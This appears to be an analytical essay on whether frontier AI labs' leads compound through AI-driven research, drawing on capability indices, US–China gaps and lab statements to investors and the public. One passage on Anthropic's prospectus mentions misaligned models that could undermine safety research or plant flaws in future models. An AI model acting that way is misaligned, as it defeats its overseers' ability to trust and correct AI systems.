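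Lifland (2026) is less optimistic in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

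A waiting period directly slows the compounding of a lead, because it stops a lab from immediately using its best model to build the next one. But it does not automatically bring rivals closer. Suppose the leader finishes a model on 1 January and the follower finishes an equally good one on 1 April. If each waits 60 days, they start using them for research on 2 March and 31 May, and the leader still has a 90-day head start. The head start disappears only if the leader puts its model on sale before 2 March and lets the follower use it. The wait always lengthens each round of self-improvement, so fewer rounds fit into the head start.

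Amodei acknowledged a conflict in his strategy. Anthropic hopes other companies will copy its safety practices, and he thinks this "works better if you are the leading company", but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He added that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. A company can repeatedly give up part of its lead only if that lead is not decisive or the company is confident of regaining what it gave up.

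### Whether 14 days is trivial

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's voluntary wait almost worthless. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond human control. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days, and he considers even this optimistic. He also objects that Amodei would not adopt the longer waits unless competitors had to do the same. He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do.

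Lifland had called the 14-day wait "non-negligible" a day earlier. In his model, adopting it throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of wide distributions.

Lifland estimates a smaller delay than Häggström does, but their main disagreement is about whether to welcome a small one. Lifland does, partly because it lets a lab practise a method that could later be much stricter, though he too wants a longer delay.

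If American labs are only a few months apart, a company that lost 84 days to its rivals could lose most or all of its lead. Anthropic would lose fewer than 84 days, because its staff can keep working with older models during each wait. But even a measure too weak to make AI much safer can hurt a company that adopts it alone. This supports Amodei's case for a law that binds everyone, but it doesn't support making the legal wait as short as 60 days.

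The six-week delay probably matters less than it appears. Amodei called it "very substantial" in such a close race, but in Lifland's model it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic can continue its other research and start the next training run with better methods. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

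OpenAI's experience over the summer also suggests that restricting one model or one stage of training may redirect a lab's effort without slowing it much. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after finding preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week. Researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the decline and implies that total use fell by only about 2%. Lifland prefers limits on the compute that labs may use for AI research, which would be harder to get around by moving work to other models or stages of training.

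Häggström's alternative is for a lab to stop unilaterally and publicly explain why. How long this would delay progress depends on the lab's lead. If Anthropic stopped while three months ahead, a rival would reach the same point within three months unless it slowed down too. Anthropic could delay progress by years only if it had the kind of lead it once described to investors. Supporters of stopping hope that a dramatic gesture would persuade governments and other labs to act, which is possible but hard to predict.

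Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Amodei's refusal to stop. The commenter argued that if AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance when someone else does, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. The argument depends entirely on those invented numbers, and every lab may believe it is more careful than the others.

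### From a forecast to a goal

OpenAI wanted gradual change in 2023 and predicted it in 2025. Amodei predicted a "soft takeoff" in February 2026, but by September he believed that AI self-improvement could advance faster than people's ability to control it unless companies and governments slowed it down. He wrote that even with pacing, "progress will still seem fast".

Anthropic's forecast about daily life has changed much less. In June it still expected bottlenecks to set the pace of change most people feel, even if the lab developing the AI "runs at the speed of compute". So it expects AI to spread gradually without intervention, but governments and labs would now have to act to keep capability growth gradual.

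This removes much of the earlier tension about capability. It is consistent to say that self-improvement could run away and that governments should prevent it. Pacing could also support Amodei's forecast of three or four surviving companies, because a legal limit on self-improvement would make it harder for one of them to leave the others behind. His February argument did not assume such a limit, so the later proposal makes the forecast easier to defend but does not show that it was well founded when he made it.

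Labs are also much less certain to achieve a goal than to state one. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a New York Times article reporting that some of Anthropic's staff asked whether it should stop training better models even if competitors continued. According to the article, Amodei rejected the idea and said the company could pace itself "without shooting itself in the foot". The newsletter also quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path and "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth. If he is right, waiting 60 to 90 days per model would fall far short of making the change gradual.

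Amodei's plan also depends on the race staying close. Labs a few months apart have a reason to accept common limits, because none of them can be sure of winning. A lab years ahead would have the least to gain from such an agreement. It would also need one least, because it could slow down alone without losing its lead. If self-improvement is going to produce the runaway advantage he warned about in January, governments have to impose the limits before that happens.

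## Whether leads have grown, 2023 to 2026

If leads in AI compound, then as AI speeds up research more, first place should change hands less often, rivals should take longer to match each new record, and fewer labs should stay near the front. How long rivals take to catch up matters most, because a lab could hold first place for years while never being more than a few weeks ahead.

Most of the record comes from a period when AI did little to speed up research. In February 2026, Amodei estimated the speed-up at no more than 20%. That autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic had doubled its pace. The years up to 2025 are therefore mainly a baseline, and the second half of 2026 is the first real test of whether AI speed-ups widen leads.

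### How long each record lasted

Epoch AI has published dated scores for models released since early 2023 on its capabilities index, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table lists each model that took first place from another company, and how long it took any other company to release a model that scored at least as well.

| Date | New leader | Months until another company matched it | Months until a Chinese company matched it |
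|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | 12 | 18 |
| February 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 7 |
| April 2024 | OpenAI, GPT-4 Turbo | 2 | 5 |
| June 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 6 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI, o1-mini | 4 | 4 |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Less than 1 | 4 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, o3 | 7 | 9 |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | Less than 1 | 6 |
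| December 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 7 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | About 3 | Not by mid-August |

OpenAI regained first place with GPT-6 Astra, which was out by early September and scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. So first place changed hands four times in 2024, four times in 2025 and twice in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

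The time leads have not grown either. Rivals took an average of 2.6 months to match the records set in 2024, 3.2 months for those set in 2025 and 2.8 months for those set in 2026. These averages cover every model that set a record, including those that extended a company's own lead. The longest lead is still the one OpenAI had with GPT-4, before AI was much use to researchers.

Small differences in score mean little. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which easily includes the 161.7 scored by the previous leader, GPT-5.5 Pro. When two labs are level, chance partly decides which one comes first, so frequent changes of leader are better evidence of a close race than of real overtaking. The seven-month lead of o3 also overstates OpenAI's advantage, since xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it after 12 weeks. OpenAI held first place for about four-fifths of the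 period, but its leads stayed short.

Who leads also depends on the test. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI's model scored slightly higher on Epoch's index, but METR's estimates were about 12 hours for Anthropic's model and just under six for OpenAI's. Estimates for tasks this long are very uncertain, and METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases because its capacity is limited. This makes its measurements a poor way to track leads of a few months.

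By autumn the two companies had different strengths. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. That three-point gap is about 11 weeks of progress at the index's recent pace. If AI speeds up AI research mainly by writing code, the gap may matter more than the overall ranking. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new test covering fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but judged it bad at software engineering. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models top Epoch's index but that neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

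None of this rules out that compounding has begun. Suppose Anthropic worked at twice its old pace from July through November 2026 and its nearest rival at 1.5 times. Anthropic would gain two and a half months of progress, measured at the old pace, over its rival, which could cover that distance in about seven weeks at its new pace. Ordinary variation in release dates changes the figures in the table by more than that.

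The top score on the index has risen fairly steadily since late 2024, by 14 points a year compared with 6 before, and had not sped up further by September. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 is less than a point above the trend line for early September. The acceleration METR found inside Anthropic may not have reached released models yet.

### How many labs stay close

One way to count the labs near the front is to include those that can match the best model of six months earlier. By Epoch's scores, five labs met that standard in mid-August 2024: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French company Mistral. Five met it a year later, with xAI and Alibaba in place of Meta and Mistral. In mid-August 2026 the five were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Moonshot, and xAI missed by less than a tenth of a point. The standard was easier to meet in 2024 because the model to match,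 GPT-4, was already 17 months old.

With a limit of three months instead of six, the count falls from three labs to one, then rises to two. The two in 2026 were OpenAI and Anthropic, and other rankings from that time also put them ahead of the rest. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, ranked Meta third among the labs and Google seventh. In a later version of its index, it gave Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra 53 points each and Meta's best model 48.

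This is the best evidence that the field is narrowing, but Google is an imperfect example. It held first place as recently as December 2025. Between late February and mid-August 2026, the only new Gemini models on Epoch's list were from the smaller Flash series, and the lack of a new large model makes Google look further behind than it is. In November, Kan and colleagues called Google's new Gemini 4 Neon an "impressive improvement", but they also thought it was overrated.

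### The distance between America and China

Chinese companies have never held first place on the index. Epoch AI found that their models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The longest lag in the table is 18 months, for GPT-4, but a DeepSeek model came within 1.6 points of GPT-4 after 14 months, so a slight revision of the scores could account for the 4-month difference between the two maximums. Since then the lag has varied between 4 and 9 months without a clear trend.

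The gap in points swings widely with each release. It was almost 11 points in late April 2026, just after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and only about five in mid-July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Judging by the gap on a single date, China would have seemed to be falling behind in April and catching up in July.

Companies' own figures do little to settle whether leads have grown. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 tests published by Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But on Epoch's index, an American model had reached Kimi K3's level more than four months earlier.

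The US government runs its own tests. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the best American models. By DeepSeek's figures the lag was about two months. CAISI borrowed a method from exam marking, in which the chance of success depends on the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

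It estimated both from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks, and chose the tests before seeing the scores. DeepSeek's model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on published mathematics problems, scoring 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on one set. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Overall, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than 12 times those of DeepSeek's model.

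CAISI judged DeepSeek's model to be about as good as GPT-5, and Epoch's scores for the two are less than a point apart. This agreement makes the estimate of an eight-month lag fairly convincing for that model. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag for a newer Chinese model. GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good overall as an American model from December and about as good at hacking as one from February.

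Epoch AI also tracks open-weight models, which anyone can download and which now come mostly from Chinese companies. It put their lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months for the period since January 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening. The average gap was also 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The two measures can differ because the frontier moves in jumps, so a follower can pass a fairly recent record and still be far below the current one. Epoch AI also notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to known tests, in which case the real gap is larger.

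The most recent figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in hacking in October 2026. CAISI's July comparison implied a gap of four months for its predecessor, but the tests differ, so the longer figure is only a hint that the gap has grown. A model half a year behind can still be dangerous. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

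### How followers catch up

Followers have stayed within months of the leaders partly because they can learn from almost any model a leader sells. One way they do this is distillation, in which a company sends a rival's model a large number of questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. This saves much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. Distillation works best on the kinds of questions the company asked. That may help explain why DeepSeek's model did well on familiar tests and worse on unpublished ones, though tuning a model to known tests would have the same effect.

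Methods spread even faster than models. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek and Google had their own in January 2025, and Anthropic had one in February. Learning that an approach works helps a rival even without knowing the details, because it can avoid spending money on approaches that don't. DeepSeek also released its model's weights, so everyone else could study and build on it.

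People take knowledge with them when they change jobs, including which expensive experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, whose Claude 3 Opus was the first model from outside OpenAI to match GPT-4. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines in early 2025, and it reached GPT-5's level in July 2026, eleven months after OpenAI did.

Followers also pay less. They can buy newer chips that do more work for the same money, while the leader has already committed much of its budget to older ones. Better algorithms lower the cost further. Amodei estimated a fourfold fall each year, and at that rate a company eight months behind would pay about 40% of what the leader paid. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Export controls keep Chinese companies from buying many of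 the best chips, so it is more impressive that their lag has stayed steady.

These routes help a follower reach a level others have already reached, but they do much less to help it get ahead. They also depend on what leaks out, and a lab can keep its best model private.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Every public ranking leaves out models that labs have not released. CAISI's July assessment is unusual in including one, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared only with selected organisations.

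| Test | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting software in another language | 80% | 61% | 78% |
| Building attacks on a browser engine | 57% | 38% | 41% |
| Solving hacking puzzles | 66% | 48% | 71% |

Anthropic already had Mythos Preview in April, yet Opus 4.8, which it sold from late May, was much weaker on all three tests. Anyone judging Anthropic by its public models that spring would have underestimated it. But Mythos Preview was not far ahead of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that April, and scored lower than GPT-5.5 on the hacking puzzles. In this one case, counting the private model makes the race look closer than the public scores did.

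Leads may have become harder to measure. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, independent evaluators could not test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. Released models are also becoming harder to score. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards flag a request, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead. Artificial Analysis found that this happened on roughly 8% of its tasks.

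A longer delay before release can hide a growing lead. Suppose a lab is three months ahead of its rival and both release their models one month after finishing them, so the public sees a three-month lead. If the lab's lead grows to eight months but it starts waiting six months before each release, while its rival still waits one, the public still sees a three-month lead. Public data can rule out a large lead in released models, but not in the models used inside the labs.

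### The same theorems, weeks apart

Outsiders got some evidence about these private systems from mathematics in autumn 2026. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered the news two days later on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, and by 1 November they were also discussing a result from Anthropic. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic's paper, reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's refutation on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement.

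On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. The theorem shows that computing the permanent of a large grid of numbers takes far more additions and multiplications than computing the determinant, a similar-looking quantity. It is an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP, and had been open since the late 1970s.

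The October dates are good evidence that neither lab was far ahead in mathematics. Anthropic's model found its method before OpenAI had told anyone the hypothesis was false, so Anthropic was not following a published result. A lab a year ahead could probably have solved the problem in 2025, and it would have had good reason to announce it. The November dates are weaker evidence, because either company might have held a finished proof for some time and released it when it heard about the other's.

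However, two labs' systems may solve the same problem even if one could solve much harder problems, or could solve that one with far less compute. Mathematics is also a poor guide to AI research. A computer can check a proof quickly and with little compute, so AI can practise on millions of them, whereas testing a training method takes chips and time. One lab could therefore be pulling ahead in building AI while the two are level in mathematics.

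### The 2023 prediction so far

Anthropic expected that nobody would catch up with the makers of the best 2025/26 models in later cycles. Those cycles have barely begun, so this central claim is still untested. On the 18-month schedule Anthropic described at the time, the first would run until about mid-2028.

No single company entered this period with the kind of lead the prediction requires. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each held first place at some point in 2025 and 2026, and a rival usually overtook them within months.

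The prediction is more accurate if it means that a small group would leave everyone else behind. Since GPT-4, nobody outside those three companies has held first place. But the group's lead has not grown. Chinese companies matched American records about as quickly in 2026 as in 2024, and Thinking Machines came within a year of the frontier despite starting in 2025.

The prediction looks weakest if the lead was supposed to come from money, which is the most likely reading of the investor document. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, whereas Anthropic began 2026 with annualised revenue of about $10 billion. Even so, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind the best American models. Richer companies can stay ahead, but so far their wealth has not stopped poorer ones from following closely.

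Anthropic could still turn out to be right, because automated research might give the leaders an advantage that followers cannot copy from public models. The clearest sign would be rivals taking longer to match each new record, perhaps more than a year by 2028, while the leaders' progress sped up. The prediction fails if a company outside the three takes first place before 2028.

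## Whether audience and incentive explain the difference

Anthropic made its boldest prediction about leads to people it was asking for money, whereas Amodei forecast three or four surviving companies on a public podcast. Leaders may be saying whatever suits the listener, but three other explanations would also account for the mixture of predictions about runaway leads and gradual change.

The claims may concern different things, such as capability in a lab and change in a hospital. If so, a leader should be willing to make both in the same text and able to explain how they fit together when asked.

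If leaders fit their claims to the audience, they should talk about runaway leads mostly to investors and officials, and about gradual change mostly to the public. The same person might switch between the two claims within weeks and would avoid putting both in one document.

If leaders have changed their minds, their claims should differ more by date than by audience. They should make one claim to everyone up to some point and the other afterwards.

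Leaders may also be unsure whether to expect a runaway lead or gradual change, and stress whichever is relevant to the question they are answering. If so, their statements should be full of conditions and probabilities, and their spending should also hedge between the two.

More than one of these explanations can be true. A leader who is unsure can stress whichever case suits the audience without lying.

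### Eleven statements by audience

The table covers February 2023 to October 2026. It favours prominent texts relevant to both leads and pace, and adds a technical plan for researchers and publicly available investor material. The August 2025 forecast comes from Kahn (2025), *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. The last row draws on Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, and Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

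| Date | Speaker | Audience | On leads | On pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Altman | Public | An autocracy with a decisive lead could do great harm | Prefers a gradual transition but expects quick final stages |
| April 2023 | Anthropic | Investors | Nobody will catch the makers of the best 2025/26 models | AI could begin to automate much of the economy |
| October 2024 | Amodei | Public | Democracies might make a temporary lead durable | Biology speeds up about tenfold |
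| March 2025 | Amodei | Policy experts | Whoever dominates AI will dominate everywhere | Cures could take five years or thirty, depending on regulation |
| April 2025 | Google DeepMind staff | Researchers | No forecast | Acceleration is plausible, and capability rises smoothly with effort |
| June 2025 | Hassabis | Public | A slight lead might become a chasm or might not matter | An incremental shift, with effects over a decade or more |
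| June 2025 | Altman | Public | Superintelligence should not be too concentrated | One smooth curve, perhaps with a decade of research in a year |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | Investors | None reported | Revenue of up to $26 billion in 2026 and $70 billion in 2028 |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Public | Self-improvement risks a runaway advantage | Smooth progress, but AI may build its successor within two years |
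| February 2026 | Amodei | Public | Three or four companies will share the market | A soft takeoff |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Investors | It will lose to rivals without RSI | Capability may outrun safety measures |

Two of the three statements to investors are about leads, but three statements are too few to establish a pattern. If half of all statements were about leads, a random three would include at least two about leads half the time. All three also come from Anthropic, so the table can't show whether the audience or the company explains the emphasis. The table includes no private meetings with officials, where tailoring a message would be easiest. Investors and officials can also read the public essays.

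Even a strong link between audience and message would not reveal a speaker's motive. An honest speaker would also talk about leads to investors, who want to know which lab will win, and about slow clinical trials to patients, who want to know when a cure will arrive.

### What each claim is worth to a lab

Lab leaders do have an incentive to forecast a runaway lead when raising money, because the forecast gives investors a reason to hurry, as in Anthropic's 2023 pitch. Anthropic also set the decisive moment in 2025 or 2026, which left it time to catch up with OpenAI but left newcomers almost none.

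The possibility of a runaway lead is also a strong argument for export controls, which hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic has lost some goodwill over these controls; Kahn reports that the company clashed with Nvidia's Jensen Huang about them. Nvidia makes money by selling chips, so each company's position matches its commercial interest.

Gradual change is a more comfortable message for the public and for regulators, who have less reason to intervene if society will have time to adapt. A forecast that several firms will share the market eases worries about monopoly, but investors may like it too, because Amodei predicted high entry costs and healthy profits for the companies that survive. Since the forecast could please both regulators and investors, it is hard to tell which audience it is meant for.

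Hassabis is a partial comparison because his incentives differ. Google owns DeepMind and can pay for its research from other businesses, so he does not need to persuade outside investors that time is running out. Yet in his WIRED interview he raised both a possible chasm and incremental change. This is some evidence that people can hold both views without having a funding round to promote, though he was answering a question about runaway leads and called the matter unknown.

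### What Anthropic told investors under securities law

Anthropic filed its prospectus for an initial public offering (IPO) on 26 October 2026. In the United States, IPO buyers can sue a company over a material falsehood or omission in its registration statement, usually without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Fraud law also covers private fundraising such as Anthropic's 2023 round, but investors there generally have to prove intent. Anthropic notes on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that no regulator has passed judgment on the prospectus's accuracy.

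Legal pressure favors warnings over promises, because a company may be sued over a broken promise but a warning that never comes true does it little harm. Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to Mills. A danger's inclusion in such a long list is weak evidence that Anthropic expects it.

Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) counts nine risk factors about safety in Anthropic's S-1. Six concern AI itself, and these cover RSI as well as weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic as telling investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Anthropic warned that misaligned models could undermine this work or introduce flaws into future models. The filing's account of how Anthropic does its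 research matches what the company told the public in June about AI speeding up that research.

Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement (RSI), as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and he reads the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals without it. In 2023 Anthropic had told investors that it could gain a lead nobody could close, but now it was warning them that it might be left behind. Both statements fit a belief in compounding leads, but the later one also fits ordinary competition, in which a company that stops improving its product loses customers. Lawyers may have had more to do with the change from promise to warning than any change of belief did.

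Mills reports that Anthropic told investors its success depends largely on developing the best frontier intelligence. In February, Amodei described three or four companies whose models are good at different things, and such companies could prosper without being the best overall. The two statements are in tension but do not contradict each other, because a company can survive in second place and still do much worse than it would in first.

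The revenue figures allow a stricter comparison. In February, Amodei had used them as evidence that AI was spreading very fast but not instantly.

| Year | Revenue Amodei gave in the interview | Revenue in the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $100 million | $41 million |
| 2025 | $9–10 billion | $4.59 billion |

The prospectus figures are less than half as large, but the two sets measure different things. Kahn describes the figure of nearly $10 billion as an annualised rate at the end of the year, which assumes that recent sales continue at the same pace for twelve months. A company whose sales grow steadily tenfold over a year takes in only about 39% of its final annualised rate during that year. Amodei's argument depends on the growth rate, and by the prospectus figures revenue grew 10.6-fold a year, slightly faster than he had implied.

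Anthropic's earlier forecasts to investors were too low. In August 2025 it thought it might bring in as much as $26 billion in 2026. It took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of that year, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). It had also expected to break even in 2028, but Huxiu reports an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter of 2026.

These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the audience explanation, under which investors should hear the most exciting numbers. The $70 billion that Anthropic suggested to investors for 2028 is well below the "low hundreds of billions" in the slow scenario that Amodei described on a public podcast six months later. Rapid growth in those six months may account for much of the difference, but investors still heard the more gradual forecast.

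Anthropic's growth has since slowed. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. At that pace revenue would grow 4.4-fold in a year, while growing tenfold would require 78% a quarter. He thinks Anthropic struggled because customers disliked several of its models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. A company with a runaway lead should not lose ground because a rival releases a good model, so Anthropic evidently did not have a runaway lead in the market that quarter.

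The prospectus also contains the best evidence that Anthropic adjusts its emphasis. Mowshowitz thinks the company tries to sound as normal as possible, mentioning existential risk only briefly and playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic writes at length about risks to shareholders and says little about risks to everyone else. A month earlier, Amodei had warned the public that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within a year. Yet Anthropic did tell investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries. Anthropic makes frightening claims to both audiences but emphasizes them much less to investors.

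OpenAI offers nothing comparable yet. It had filed a confidential draft by June 2026 and should go public in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Until it publishes a prospectus, outsiders can rely only on leaked forecasts, such as the one Kahn cites, in which OpenAI breaks even in 2030.

### Both claims to the same readers

The main problem with the audience explanation is that leaders often make both claims in the same text. Amodei did so in his essays of October 2024 and January 2026. He would be unlikely to publish both claims on his own website if he were trying to keep two audiences apart.

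Amodei also defended the combination when Schneider and Patel challenged it. His answers were incomplete, but he did not drop either claim. Mowshowitz likewise found that much of the prospectus repeated to investors what Anthropic had often said in public.

Leaders seem to sound more or less certain depending on their audience. Amodei was more tentative about an American lead in his DeepSeek essay than in the Wall Street Journal or at CFR. That may be entirely because a newspaper article or a live conversation leaves less room for qualifications than an essay, but he made his strongest claims when he was arguing for policy.

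A change of mind explains only part of the difference. OpenAI said in 2025 that it no longer expected AGI to arrive all at once, but Altman's essay of February 2023 had already called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". If OpenAI changed its forecast, it did so at least two years before announcing it. Amodei has talked about both lasting leads and gradual change since 2024. He has clearly changed his mind about slowing down, though, which he thought made little sense in 2023 and demanded in 2026.

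Uncertainty explains Hassabis's statements very well and Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* fairly well, since both men used "if" for the most dramatic cases. It also explains Amodei's January essay, which described a risk rather than a certainty. It does not explain his forecast of three or four companies, which he made without saying what would happen if self-improvement took off. A difference in subject better explains most of the other pairs of statements, and audience accounts for some of the tone.

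### The regulatory capture charge

David Sacks, a venture investor who advises President Trump on AI, thinks Anthropic's warnings are a business strategy. In October 2025 he responded to a speech in which the company's co-founder Jack Clark compared AI models to mysterious and unpredictable creatures by accusing Clark and Anthropic of "regulatory capture". The term normally means that an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks argues that Anthropic exaggerates threats to win support for rules that it can follow more easily than its competitors can.

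Anthropic rejects this. Amodei told Kahn in an interview that the company had "lots of friends in the Trump administration" and agreed with it on issues such as building more power plants. His reply answers the suggestion that Anthropic is a partisan enemy, but it doesn't address whether the rules Anthropic supports would help the company.

Some regulations that AI labs support might help them shut out competitors. Anthropic, for example, supported a California law that makes developers of powerful AI disclose how they plan to avert catastrophes. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford the paperwork, while a new entrant may find it a nuisance. But the law would be a weak way to shut out competitors, because it doesn't cover most small startups and complying costs very little compared with training a powerful model.

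The charge of self-interest is more plausible for proposals to pace AI development. If the leading labs all slowed down together, each could keep its market share, and their lawyers could defend the arrangement as a safety measure. This might suit three or four established companies very well, but they would risk losing their lead over Chinese labs. Amodei's proposed speed limit would also constrain the developer of the best model first, and Anthropic hopes to be that developer.

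Anthropic doesn't just tell officials what they want to hear, and will sometimes anger the government despite serious consequences. Nolan reports that in February 2026 Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a national security risk. The dispute was about weapons and surveillance, so it isn't evidence of whether Amodei believes in runaway leads.

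Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and three days later it published *When AI builds itself*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that some observers similarly wondered whether the company was stirring up excitement among investors before selling shares.

The timing is suggestive but proves little. Anthropic had been writing about AI speeding up AI research since March 2023. The company also had a reason to be careful, because American law restricts publicity that could increase demand for shares before an offering. Investors were evidently not put off. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) reports that in November they paid $83 a share, above the expected range of $70 to $78. That price does not show whether they bought because of the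 talk of self-improvement or because revenue had risen thirteenfold.

Even when a charge of self-interest is correct, it doesn't make the claim false. Sacks has shown that Anthropic could benefit if people believed its warnings, which is a reason to look for independent evidence such as METR's measurements.

### Doubts about OpenAI's messaging

Critics of OpenAI have questioned whether its 2023 essay expressed Altman's own views. In the essay, OpenAI promised to "operate as if these risks are existential" and thanked several people known for their concern about AI risk, including Christiano, Nate Soares of MIRI and Clark of Anthropic. The critics thought Altman might have believed what he published, written it to satisfy people around him, or barely noticed the contents because somebody else wrote it. They were inclined to distrust him because they thought he had a record of insincerity.

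Others replied that the acknowledgments show only that these people received drafts. Soares sent comments, but no discussion followed. Altman seems to have asked for the comments himself, which makes it unlikely that he ignored the essay.

If Altman wrote to please safety-minded colleagues, OpenAI's caution should have faded as they left. Two of the people he thanked, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats on its board. OpenAI later dropped its promise to step aside for a careful rival, which fits this prediction. But in September 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki, was still hoping for voluntary slowdowns and warning that no lab had solved alignment. Altman also kept forecasting smooth progress after those colleagues left. The critics have better reason to doubt OpenAI's promises than to doubt that it believes its forecasts.

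### What the labs did with their money

Actions are harder to fake than essays because they use up money or other resources, but they are evidence of what a lab's leaders believe only if belief in runaway leads and belief in gradual change would lead to different actions. Suppose another $100 billion of compute would raise a lab's chance of winning by two percentage points. If the winner gets a permanent lead worth $10 trillion, the extra chance is worth $200 billion and the lab should buy the compute. If the prize is worth $1 trillion, the extra chance is worth only $20 billion, far less than the compute costs. A lab that believes in runaway leads should therefore be willing to take much larger risks.

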